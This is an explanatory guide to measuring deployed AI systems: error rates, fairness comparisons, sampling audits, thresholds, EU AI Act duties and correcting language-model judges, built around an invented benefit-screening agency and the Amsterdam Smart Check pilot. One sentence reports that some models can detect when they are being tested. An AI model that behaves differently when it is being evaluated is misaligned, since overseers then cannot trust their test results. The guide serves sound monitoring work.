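# AI assurance metrics for deployed systems: error rates, demographic bias, data poisoning and training-data records

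## What assurance metrics measure and the terms they use

AI assurance means measuring and evaluating an AI system, and communicating the results, so that others have evidence to judge claims about it. A city might claim that its model picks out faulty benefit applications better than its staff do, or a hospital that a risk score works as well for women as for men. The term comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) breaks the work into steps: gathering data on how the system functions, assessing its risks and effects (against an agreed benchmark, for instance), and reporting the findings to the people who rely on it.

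Other definitions have a different emphasis. Powell and Oswald (2024), in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, write for agencies that buy AI from outside suppliers. They want agencies to ask, throughout a system's life, whether it does everything it should and nothing it should not, and whether it suits the particular use. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, distinguish assurance from auditing. For them, an audit examines a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, and looks for failures to comply with rules. Assurance also covers how people built and run the system, and it aims at improvement. They acknowledge that some researchers use "audit" for both, and in practice both use the same metrics.

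The developer, the organisation that uses the system or an outside firm can do the assurance work. None of them has a mature set of rules to follow yet, so anyone who takes or reviews the measurements needs to understand what each number means. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes technical standards for AI assurance as still developing, and cites a World Privacy Forum finding that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm. In January 2026 the government chose NPL, the UK's national measurement institute, to lead a new Centre for AI Measurement.

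### Why tests before release do not settle the matter

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) divides an assurance case into a claim, the evidence, and an argument that connects them. The argument must justify using evidence from one set of conditions to support a claim about the system in the field. A test score from before release is evidence, but how strongly it supports a claim about live use depends on how closely live use resembles the test.

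Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications for likely errors. Before the live pilot, the city stated in the Dutch government's algorithm register that the model could judge better than a staff member which applications deserved investigation. Internal tests supported this claim, showing a 20% improvement in accuracy, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In the pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 applications, Smart Check flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that warranted a closer look.

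The pattern of wrongful flags also changed between testing and the pilot, although Amsterdam had tested the model more carefully than most public bodies do. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports analysed the model and the city's outcome data for *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. An early version had wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones. The city corrected this, and the gap largely disappeared in testing. In the pilot, however, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women more often than men. The city ended the pilot in November 2023.

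A deployed system includes the model, the surrounding software, the settings, the data feeds and the people who use it, so a test of the model alone leaves most of the system out. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* tested three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all now old) on ten medical scenarios. On their own, the models identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. In a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public, participants who used one of the same models identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than participants who used any source they liked. Newer models might narrow that gap, but its size cannot be worked out from the models' own scores.

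In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) add that many AI systems give different outputs for the same input and that some models can detect when they are being tested. Both are reasons to keep measuring systems after release.

### Four kinds of measurement

Error rates measure how often a system is wrong. Whoever monitors the system records a starting rate, called the baseline, and compares later rates with it to see whether performance is changing. Performance can worsen because of drift, which is a change over time in the inputs or in how inputs relate to outcomes.

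Fairness metrics compare outcomes or errors between demographic groups to show whether the errors fall more heavily on some groups than on others.

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. Poisoning tests estimate how much corrupted data this takes. Documentation checks determine whether there is a record of where the training data came from and what was done to it. That record is the data's provenance, and the usual measure is how complete it is.

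### The benefit-screening example

The system in this example and its numbers are invented. A public agency receives 10,000 benefit applications a month. A model gives each one a risk score and flags those above a set threshold, and a person investigates every flagged application. In a typical month, 1,000 applications contain a material error, meaning one large enough to affect the payment. The model flags 1,400 applications, of which 800 contain a material error and 600 do not.

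| | Material error | No material error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 (correct flags) | 600 (wrong flags) | 1,400 |
| Not flagged | 200 (missed errors) | 8,400 (rightly left alone) | 8,600 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Statisticians call this table a confusion matrix. A "positive" case is one with a material error, so the 800 are true positives, the 600 false positives, the 200 false negatives and the 8,400 true negatives. Filling in all four cells requires the ground truth, which is the correct answer for every application, including those no investigator opened. Real agencies seldom have the ground truth, but the example assumes it so that the arithmetic is exact.

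Four rates follow from the table:

- Recall is the share of truly positive cases that the model flags: 800 / 1,000 = 80%. The other 20% is the false negative rate. Medical researchers call recall "sensitivity".
- The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that the model wrongly flags: 600 / 9,000 = 6.7%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive: 800 / 1,400 = 57%.
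- The overall error rate is the share of all cases that the model gets wrong: (600 + 200) / 10,000 = 8%.

The false positive rate is easily confused with the share of flags that are wrong. Both are calculated from the same 600 wrong flags. The false positive rate divides them by the number of applicants without an error, so an applicant whose form is in order has a 6.7% chance of being investigated. The share of flags that are wrong divides them by the number of applicants the model flagged, so an investigator who opens a flagged file has a 43% chance of finding no error.

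The overall error rate is not very informative by itself. A model that never flagged anyone would miss all 1,000 errors and be wrong in 10% of cases, only two percentage points more than the original model. A very cautious model that flagged 200 applications, all correctly, and missed the other 800 errors would have the same 8% error rate as the original. It would wrongly flag nobody, but its recall would be 20%. An agency that knew only the overall error rate could not tell the cautious model from the original.

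### Base rates

The never-flagging model looks respectable because most applications have no error. The share that do is the base rate, here 1,000 out of 10,000, or 10%. Recall and the false positive rate each look at only one side of the table, so a change in the base rate does not by itself alter them. It does alter precision:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

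With the example's figures, this gives 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.06), or 57%. Suppose instead that only 2% of applications contain an error and that the model keeps the same recall and false positive rate. It would then make 160 correct flags and about 653 wrong ones, so precision would drop to about 20%. Four out of five investigations would find no error, even though the model could still tell the two kinds of application apart as well as before.

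Precision can be lower still in real systems. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, built a model to predict which surgical patients at US veterans' hospitals would die within 30 days. About 1% of the patients died, and the model had a recall of 82% and a precision of 3.7%. Precision that low is easier to accept when a flag leads to an extra check by a nurse than when it leads to a home visit from a fraud investigator.

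A model can also learn the wrong base rate from its training data. In Amsterdam, more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. Lighthouse Reports considers it unsurprising that a model trained on this data flagged too many people, and thinks a higher threshold would have fixed the excess flagging. The mismatch in base rates would not explain why the bias changed direction.

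Base rates can differ between groups as well. The invented agency's applicants fall into two:

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Applications with a material error | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |
| Correct flags | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Wrong flags | 428 | 172 | 600 |

The base rate is 9% in Group A and 14% in Group B. Whether the model treats the groups equally depends on the fairness metric used.

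### Confidence intervals

An agency estimates these rates from a sample. Suppose checkers examine a random selection of applications, find 100 with a material error, and see that the model had flagged 80 of them. Estimated recall is 80%, but another random selection might have given 75% or 84%. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If the agency drew many samples and computed a 95% interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value.

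For a proportion p from n cases, a common approximation of the 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 80 out of 100, the interval runs from about 72% to 88%. With 800 out of 1,000, it runs from about 77.5% to 82.5%, so ten times as many cases make it roughly a third as wide. Estimates for small groups therefore have wider intervals. Of 100 errors in the sample, about 28 would come from Group B, and an estimate of 80% for that group would have an interval of roughly 65% to 95%. The interval accounts only for random sampling error. If the checkers mislabel cases, or the sample is not random, the true value may lie well outside it.

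A clinical trial shows how to read a 95% interval. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* followed 9,691 patients at 16 facilities in Kenya, where some clinicians had help from an AI model and others did not. After statistical adjustment, the odds of treatment failure with the model were 0.77 times the odds without it, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The data were therefore compatible with a large reduction in the odds, no effect (a ratio of 1) or a slight increase. The researchers concluded that any benefit was probably modest.

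### Training, fine-tuning and language models

A model acquires its behaviour from examples during training. Software repeatedly compares the model's outputs with the examples and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the mismatch. Amsterdam's model learned from 3,400 past investigations. If caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could have learned those mistakes as if they were facts about the applicants.

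Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples, usually to fit it to a particular job. It needs much less data than the original training, but bad examples can still damage the model.

A language model first learns to predict what comes next in a passage by training on a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it to respond usefully to requests. *How Can the Clinical Aptitude of AI Assistants Be Assayed?* gives the example of GPT-4, whose first stage of training used billions of human-written words. Language models make assurance harder because the organisation that deploys one has often had no say in the training data and may never see it. Their free-text output also makes error rates harder to measure, because someone must first decide what counts as a wrong answer.

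### How the measurements depend on each other

Suppose the agency changes its application form and the screening model's recall falls from 80% to 65%. Retraining the model on the past year's investigations brings recall back to 80%, but the agency still has to repeat the group comparison, the poisoning checks and the documentation check, because its earlier results apply to the old model. If investigators looked harder at Group B that year, the new records contain more Group B errors for that reason alone, and the model may have learned to flag the group more often. Someone may also have tampered with the new records, and the documentation still describes the old ones.

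There is good evidence that group gaps can move in this way. Davis and colleagues trained models on 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery, and followed them through 2023 in a dataset of 1.7 million surgical cases. When a model's risk estimates drifted, they recalibrated the estimates with recent data rather than training a new model from scratch. These updates affected overall performance more than the gaps between groups. In periods when the gaps were already shifting, an update sometimes restored fairness and sometimes made the gap worse. Full retraining changes more of the model, so it could presumably move the gaps more.

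## Deciding what to measure and what will count as failure

The claim that a system is "accurate and fair" is too vague to test. The benefit agency could defend it by citing an overall error rate of 8%, an applicant could dispute it by citing 600 wrong flags a month, and both would have their facts right. Before looking at any results, the agency has to write a metric specification that states what it will count and which result would show the claim to be false.

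### From a claim to a metric specification

The agency first splits the claim into statements that could each turn out to be false. "Accurate" requires at least two statements, that the model flags most applications with a material error and that it flags few of the others. Both are needed because a model that flagged every application would have perfect recall, and one that flagged none would have no false positives. "Fair" becomes a statement that a particular rate is similar across particular groups. The agency then writes a separate specification for each statement.

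The statement should next define the population, meaning the cases it covers, and the unit counted, because both can change the result. If staff handle paper applications without the model, a figure for all applications will differ from a figure for those the model scored. If one person applies three times and the model wrongly flags each application, the agency has three wrong flags but has wrongly investigated only one person. The formula should give its numerator and denominator in words, since "error rate" could refer to several fractions.

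The data source identifies who decides the correct answer, and the sampling plan identifies the cases they examine. The specification also records the baseline and sets a threshold, the level that counts as failure. Finally, the agency names the person who must act on a failure and decides in advance what that person will do. For the statement about recall, the result might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
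|---|---|
| Claim | The model flags about four in five applications that contain a material error |
| Population | All applications the model scores in a calendar quarter |
| Unit counted | One application |
| Formula | Flagged applications with a material error / all applications with a material error |
| Data source | Investigators' findings for flagged applications, checkers' findings for the rest |
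| Sampling plan | Every flagged application, plus 500 unflagged ones a month chosen at random |
| Baseline | 80%, from the first full quarter of live use |
| Threshold | Failure if the quarterly estimate is below 75% |
| Person responsible | The head of benefit payments, who does not manage the team that built the model |
| Response | Recheck the findings within ten working days. If the figure stands, caseworkers choose the cases until the model passes a new test |

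The baseline comes from live use because test results may not carry over, as Amsterdam found with Smart Check.

Investigators open every flagged application anyway, so the agency only has to estimate how many errors went unflagged. Over a quarter, checkers examine 1,500 of about 25,800 unflagged applications, so each error they find stands for about 17. If they find 35, about 600 errors went unflagged. With 2,400 correct flags, that gives a recall of 80%.

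The gap between 80% and 75% allows for sampling error. If true recall stayed at 80%, the estimate would still fall below 75% by chance in about 3% of quarters. A threshold of 79% would give a false alarm in about one quarter out of three, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

The same fields work for the other kinds of measurement. The unit might be one test input in a poisoning test or one training record in a documentation check.

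### Missing baselines, thresholds and ground truth

Practitioners report that several of these fields are hard to fill in. Rao and colleagues gathered their evidence for NIST from three workshops in 2025 and a review of published work. The participants came from more than ten US federal agencies and included about 200 outside experts from universities and industry. The review began with 23 papers and grew to 87 as the team followed up citations and resources from participants. The team sorted what it collected into six categories of monitoring:

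- Functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- Operations: does its infrastructure provide a consistent service?
- Human factors: is it transparent to the people who use it, and are its outputs of high quality?
- Security: where is it vulnerable to attack and misuse?
- Compliance: does it follow the relevant laws, standards and guidelines?
- Large-scale impacts: does it have wide effects that promote or harm human flourishing?

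Error rates and drift fall under functionality, and data poisoning falls under security. Differences between demographic groups have no category of their own but come up under large-scale impacts, where a participant asked how to see whether some groups suffer more than their share of adverse events. An organisation that used the six categories as a checklist could overlook bias unless it added a comparison between groups.

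On functionality, participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines. They also wanted "deviation thresholds", which would trigger a review or correction when performance moved too far from the baseline. Ground truth was also an obstacle, because the correct answers for a live system often arrive late, cost a lot to obtain or never become available. Another participant was unsure what the plan was after monitoring detected an anomaly. The response field is meant to fill that gap.

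Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easy to find. The benefit agency would be prone to it because it can calculate precision from findings its investigators already produce, whereas measuring recall requires checking applications that nobody would otherwise have opened. If the agency reported only precision, it would never learn about the 200 errors it misses each month.

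Rao and colleagues map problems and do not prescribe methods, so they don't recommend a threshold or a procedure for setting a baseline that an agency could use. Their counts of quotations show what participants and authors chose to discuss, which is weak evidence of how common or serious each problem is. They focus on generative AI, although they consider the concepts relevant to other kinds.

### How thresholds go wrong

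"Threshold" can mean two things in a system like this one. The cut-off is the risk score above which the model flags an application, and the failure threshold is the value of a metric at which the agency has to act.

An agency that sets its failure threshold after seeing the results can nearly always pass. If recall turns out to be 72%, it can persuade itself that 70% was always acceptable. Choosing the metric afterwards has the same effect. Suppose an inadequate system has a 10% chance of passing any one test by luck, and the agency runs six independent tests and reports the best result. The chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. Writing a dated specification before testing takes little effort and guards against both problems, provided the agency reports every metric in it.

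A threshold copied from another use can be meaningless. The surgical model from Davis and colleagues had a precision of 3.7%. If the benefit agency adopted that figure as its minimum, it could flag every application and still pass, because 10% of applications contain an error.

A threshold can also distort the work it is supposed to check. Some workshop participants raised Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it as a target. If managers judge the screening team on recall alone, the team can raise recall most easily by lowering the cut-off and investigating more people. Pairing recall with a limit on the false positive rate makes that harder.

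### Choosing a cut-off by cost

A further mistake is to treat a wrong flag and a missed error as equally bad. Suppose the agency considers raising its cut-off so that the model flags 900 applications a month instead of 1,400. A missed error costs €900 in wrong payments, net of the cost of an investigation. A wrong flag costs €200 in staff time and inconvenience to the applicant. These figures are invented.

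| | Current cut-off | Higher cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 800 | 650 |
| Wrong flags | 600 | 250 |
| Missed errors | 200 | 350 |
| Overall error rate | 8% | 6% |
| Monthly cost if a wrong flag costs €200 | €300,000 | €365,000 |
| Monthly cost if a wrong flag costs €500 | €480,000 | €440,000 |

The higher cut-off has the lower error rate, but at €200 per wrong flag it costs €65,000 a month more than the lower one. The higher cut-off becomes cheaper if the agency raises its estimate of the harm to €500 per wrong flag, for example because it suspends payments during investigations and some applicants fall behind on their rent.

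Nobody can put an exact value on that harm, but the agency can decide without one. Keeping the current cut-off means 350 more wrong flags and 150 fewer missed errors, so it is the better choice if a missed error is more than about 2.3 times (350 / 150) as bad as a wrong flag. Officials and applicants' representatives can argue about that ratio directly.

The same reasoning gives a rule for a single application. If p is the probability that it contains a material error, leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × (cost of a missed error). Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of a wrong flag). Flagging is cheaper when:

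p > cost of a wrong flag / (cost of a wrong flag + cost of a missed error)

With costs of €200 and €900, the agency should flag applications with a probability of error above 18%. With costs of €500 and €900, the threshold rises to 36%. The rule works only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning about 18% of the applications with a score of 18% contain an error. The agency also needs enough investigators to open every flagged file.

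Costs can also help set the failure threshold. A fall in recall from 80% to 75% means 50 more missed errors a month, which cost €45,000. If the agency would not tolerate that loss, it needs a threshold closer to 80%, which requires a larger sample.

A public agency that counts only what it spends on investigators' time will investigate too many people, because it leaves out the delay and worry that applicants face. The cut-off with the lowest total cost could also place most of the wrong flags on one group. The total would not show this, so the agency has to compare results for each group.

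### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of this compulsory for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, so the invented agency's model would probably count as high-risk if the agency were in the EU. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed. An agency that builds its own model is both the provider and the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system.

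Article 9 of the AI Act comes closest to specifying metrics. It requires providers to test a system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke. A provider that chose its threshold after seeing the results would break this rule.

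Under the amended text of *Article 10* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate measures against them. They must also identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance. A separate article governs the use of sensitive personal data in bias checks.

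The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15* covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must achieve an "appropriate" level of each, keep performance consistent throughout the system's life, and declare the accuracy metrics and levels in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from a German research institute, lists the suitability of accuracy thresholds as an item that needs judgement in context, not a yes-or-no answer.

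After release, the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires providers to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout the system's lifetime, to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Deployers may supply some of that data. Providers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as the text from Osborne Clarke shows. An agency whose investigations take longer than that would need to keep the logs longer to match each flag to its outcome.

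Few of these duties are fully in force. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 9, 10 and 15. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems in listed uses such as benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. If the benefit model is already in use and its design stays the same, the agency therefore has until that date.

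The status of Article 72 is less clear. It belongs to a chapter that the regulation did not postpone, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists it as applying to AI in certain regulated products since 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check, do not apply yet. Until they do, a regulator probably could not enforce the monitoring duty in full.

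When the EU adopted the regulation in July 2026, it cited late technical standards and guidance, and the slow creation of national authorities, as reasons for the delay. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the EU then officially recognises them. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027. Until the standards and guidance are available, providers have to decide for themselves what "appropriate" accuracy means and be ready to defend the decision.

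The United States has a voluntary counterpart, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, first published in January 2023. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations that follow it choose metrics for their most significant risks first and document any risks that they cannot or will not measure. Documenting unmeasured risks would be useful in any set of metric specifications, because it shows a reviewer what is missing. The framework does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable, and organisations that follow it answer for their thresholds to their own management and perhaps their customers, rather than to a regulator as under the AI Act.

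### Common metrics or metrics for each use

The law and the framework both leave the choice of metrics largely to the organisation, which can then choose flattering ones. Practitioners disagree about whether leaving the choice to organisations is wise. Rao and colleagues report complaints from people who want common metrics. One participant said that teams use different logic to create metrics for each use case, which prevents them from building monitoring tools that work across systems. Some of the literature Rao and colleagues reviewed also warns that the lack of standard metrics can produce misleading measures of performance.

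Other papers in the same review argue that decisions about oversight depend heavily on context and that a monitoring measure may work in one sector but not in another. A system that works for only some inputs may still be worth using, as long as people know which ones. The benefit example supports this argument for thresholds, because two agencies with the same numbers of wrong flags and missed errors could still need different cut-offs if one suspends payments during an investigation and the other does not. Ranking agencies by precision would also be unfair to an agency with a low base rate.

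The two sides are closer than they seem, because agencies can share definitions even where they cannot share thresholds. If every agency published the four counts in its system's confusion matrix, overall and for each group, along with how it established the correct answers, anyone could calculate recall, precision or the false positive rate and compare systems on the same measures. Each agency would still set its own thresholds and explain the consequences of errors that justify them. This works well for systems that flag or classify cases, but less well for language models that write free text.

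## Finding out how often a live system is wrong

The benefit agency cannot simply publish the four counts in its confusion matrix, because it learns the result only for the 1,400 applications its investigators open each month, not for the other 8,600.

### Why correct answers are missing

If an investigation takes three months, the agency cannot calculate September's precision until December. Early results can mislead, because the files that investigators close first may be the easy ones. It is safer to group results by the month the model scored the application and wait until investigators have closed nearly all of that month's files.

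Other answers take too much staff time to check. If checking one application takes two hours, checking all the unflagged ones would take 17,200 hours a month, the work of more than 100 full-time staff.

Some cases never get a correct answer to check against, because the decision determines which cases anyone follows up. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded correct answer for a case. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it while advising a company that made small loans. If a loan officer approved a loan that an AI system would have refused, the repayment record showed which of them was right. If the officer refused a loan that the system would have approved, there was no repayment to record. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields with the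 problem, including diagnostic testing, child welfare, hiring and financial auditing. The benefit agency's situation is closest to the one in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), where the model's score determines whose outcome anyone observes. Replacing the model therefore also changes which outcomes the agency will see.

With no information about the unflagged applications, the agency can say very little about recall. It could be anywhere from 8.5%, if all 8,600 contained errors, to 100%, if none did. A common workaround is to train a second model on the cases with known outcomes and use it to predict the rest. But according to *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), the average error over all cases cannot be determined without further assumptions. Here the agency would have to make the strong assumption that a model trained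 only on applications that scored above the cut-off is also accurate for those that scored below it.

Comparing two systems is easier than measuring the error rate of one. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues on randomised trials in which humans make the final decisions, with or without help from AI. The same logic applies to two screening models. Suppose the agency randomly assigns 5,000 applications to its current model and 5,000 to a new one, and investigators find 400 errors using the current model and 320 using the new one. Random assignment gives both groups about the same number of errors, so the new model must have missed about 80 more, give or take about 50. The agency can conclude that the new model is worse without knowing how many errors either model missed.

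### Random audits of unflagged cases

The best way to estimate recall is the random check of unflagged applications that the agency's specification already includes. Suppose checkers examine 400 in one month. Since 200 of the 8,600 unflagged applications contain an error, they can expect to find about nine, or 2.3% of the sample. This miss rate is much lower than the 20% false negative rate because its denominator is all unflagged applications, not all applications with errors.

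The 95% confidence interval is 2.3% plus or minus 1.5 points, or between 73 and 327 missed errors. With 800 correct flags, recall could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. This range is rough because it is based on only nine errors. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small counts, gives about 69% to 89%. Neither range is narrow enough to test recall against the agency's 75% failure threshold. The 1,500 checks a quarter in the agency's specification would narrow the range to about 75% to 86%.

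Stratified sampling gives a more precise estimate from the same number of checks. The agency splits the unflagged applications into groups, called strata, by how likely they are to contain an error, and samples the riskier groups more heavily. It can use the model's score to form the groups. Suppose the 1,000 applications just below the cut-off contain 160 of the missed errors and the other 7,600 contain 40. Checkers examine 160 applications from the high-scoring group and 240 from the low-scoring group, multiply each group's error rate by its size, and add the two results. The range for recall shrinks to about 73% to 88%. A simple random sample would need about 800 checks to get a range this narrow.

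Checkers would find about 27 errors in total. If the agency skipped the multiplication and treated these as 27 errors in 400 ordinary applications, it would wrongly estimate 580 missed errors and a recall of 58%. Only one or two of the 27 would come from the low-scoring group, so the agency might also be tempted to stop sampling that group. It would then never discover a new kind of error that the model scores as low-risk.

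The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses random checks on a live model that scores requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, a benefit. Staff review the high-risk requests before payment. According to DWP's public record of the system, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department adds a random control group to these referrals. Staff see no risk rating and do not know that the model generated a referral, so the score should not sway them. In 2024–25 the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as the random sample.

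That ratio does not show how much fraud the model misses. If the control group represents all requests, then:

recall = ratio × share of requests flagged

In the benefit example, the model flags 14% of applications, and a flagged application is 5.7 times as likely to contain an error as a random one. Multiplying the two figures gives a recall of 80%, the share of applications with errors that the model flags. If a model flagged 5% of requests and those were only three times as likely to contain an error, its recall would be 15%. DWP does not publish the scale on which it uses its model, so outsiders cannot calculate its recall.

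DWP's labels also record staff decisions, which can be wrong. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the same system, counts a referral as correct if staff then refused payment. If they refused a claimant wrongly, the referral would still count as correct. An agency can estimate how often this happens by having a second person recheck some decisions without seeing the first decision.

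An agency that already samples its payments for other reasons may have a base rate it can use. NAO's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025-26* (2026), from the UK's public spending auditor, describes how DWP measures fraud and error in five or six benefits a year by statistical sampling and carries older rates forward for the others. Multiplying a base rate by the number of applications gives the total number of errors. Recall is the number of errors found divided by that total. This calculation needs a precise base rate. DWP's estimate of fraud and error on Universal Credit advances in 2024–25 ranges from £0 to £60 million, which is too wide to use here.

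### What counts as an error in free text

Suppose the benefit agency adds a language-model assistant that answers applicants' questions. An answer may state the right rule but leave out the deadline, and someone has to decide in advance whether that counts as an error.

This decision can more than double the error rate, as de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni found in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). Working for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, they put voting questions about ten US states to six chatbots in June 2026. They first wrote out a full answer to each ordinary voter question from official sources, including deadlines and exceptions. A language model then looked for possible mistakes, and seven analysts sorted the chatbots' responses into categories:

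- accurate, specific and clear
- incomplete or ambiguous, meaning the core answer is right but a voter who follows it could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected
- outdated
- inaccurate for some other reason
- no answer, because the chatbot declined

For questions in English, 12% of responses were outdated or inaccurate. Including incomplete responses raises the figure to 29%. The benefit agency would probably want to include them, since an applicant who misses a deadline loses money whether the assistant gave the wrong date or none. It should also report refusals separately. If it leaves them out, an assistant that declines every hard question will look more accurate than one that tries to answer.

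The error rate also depends on which questions the testers ask. In Spanish, 18% of responses were outdated or inaccurate. The researchers chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies, so they warn against reading their figures as a national average. They also asked each chatbot each question only once, although a chatbot can answer the same question differently the next time. The agency can avoid having to choose questions for its own assistant by sampling real conversations at random.

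### Using a language model as a judge

Human checkers can read only a few hundred answers a month. A second language model could grade every answer, but it will also make mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that it marks as wrong, and its specificity is the share of correct answers that it marks as correct.

Suppose the assistant gives 10,000 answers a month and 5% are wrong. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags as wrong 450 of the 500 wrong answers and 475 of the 9,500 correct ones. The measured error rate is therefore 9.25%, nearly twice the true rate, and more than half of the flagged answers are correct.

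If the agency knows how often the judge errs, it can work backwards to the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the derivation. The observed rate has two parts, the wrong answers that the judge catches and the correct answers that it wrongly marks:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

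true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the example's figures, this is (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425 / 0.85, or 5%.

The denominator measures how much better than chance the judge is. It is zero for a judge that performs at chance, so *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists better-than-chance performance as a condition of the method. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction is also unstable when the denominator is small. With 60% sensitivity and 55% specificity, the denominator is 0.60 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.15, so an error of one point in the observed rate becomes nearly seven points in the corrected rate.

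The agency must estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, which contains answers graded by both humans and the judge. When most answers are correct, a mistake about specificity changes the corrected rate far more than a mistake about sensitivity. If the judge's true specificity were 94% and the agency believed it was 95%, the corrected rate would be 6.1% instead of 5%. The same mistake about sensitivity would change the result by less than 0.1 points.

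*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction on a large scale. The researchers had GPT-5.4 decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar, and measured its accuracy on 164 pairs. Sensitivity was 87.1% and specificity 96.8%. They then applied these figures to 65,704 pairs, assuming that the judge was equally accurate on all of them. The sensitivity estimate came from only 70 similar pairs, so its 95% interval runs from about 79% to 95%. The researchers allowed for this by recalculating the result 10,000 times with resampled papers and accuracy figures. An agency that treats its sensitivity and specificity estimates as exact will report an interval that is too narrow.

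The human labels in a calibration set might be more useful on their own than for correcting the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared the two uses on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two anonymous models' responses. For all seven judges tested, a given number of human labels produced a more precise estimate alone than when used to correct the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the judges for which correction came closest to matching the labels alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, a corrected judge could do better than the human labels alone.

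### Combining human and machine labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes better use of the same labels. Humans grade a small random sample, and the judge grades both that sample and everything else. The agency starts from the human result and adjusts it if the judge's grades suggest that the sample was unusually good or bad:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the sample)

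Suppose humans find that 4.5% of 400 sampled answers are wrong. The judge marks 8.5% of the sample as wrong, but 9.25% of all answers. The sample probably contained slightly too few wrong answers, so the estimate should go up by λ times the 0.75-point difference. The original method sets λ to 1, which gives 5.25%. A later version, PPI++, chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise, so a poor judge gets less weight. Here the best λ is about 0.46, which gives 4.8%.

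For the invented assistant, with a true error rate of 5%, 400 human labels and 10,000 machine labels, the expected margins are:

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±2.1 points |
| Judge corrected with the Rogan–Gladen formula | ±2.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±2.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | ±1.7 points |

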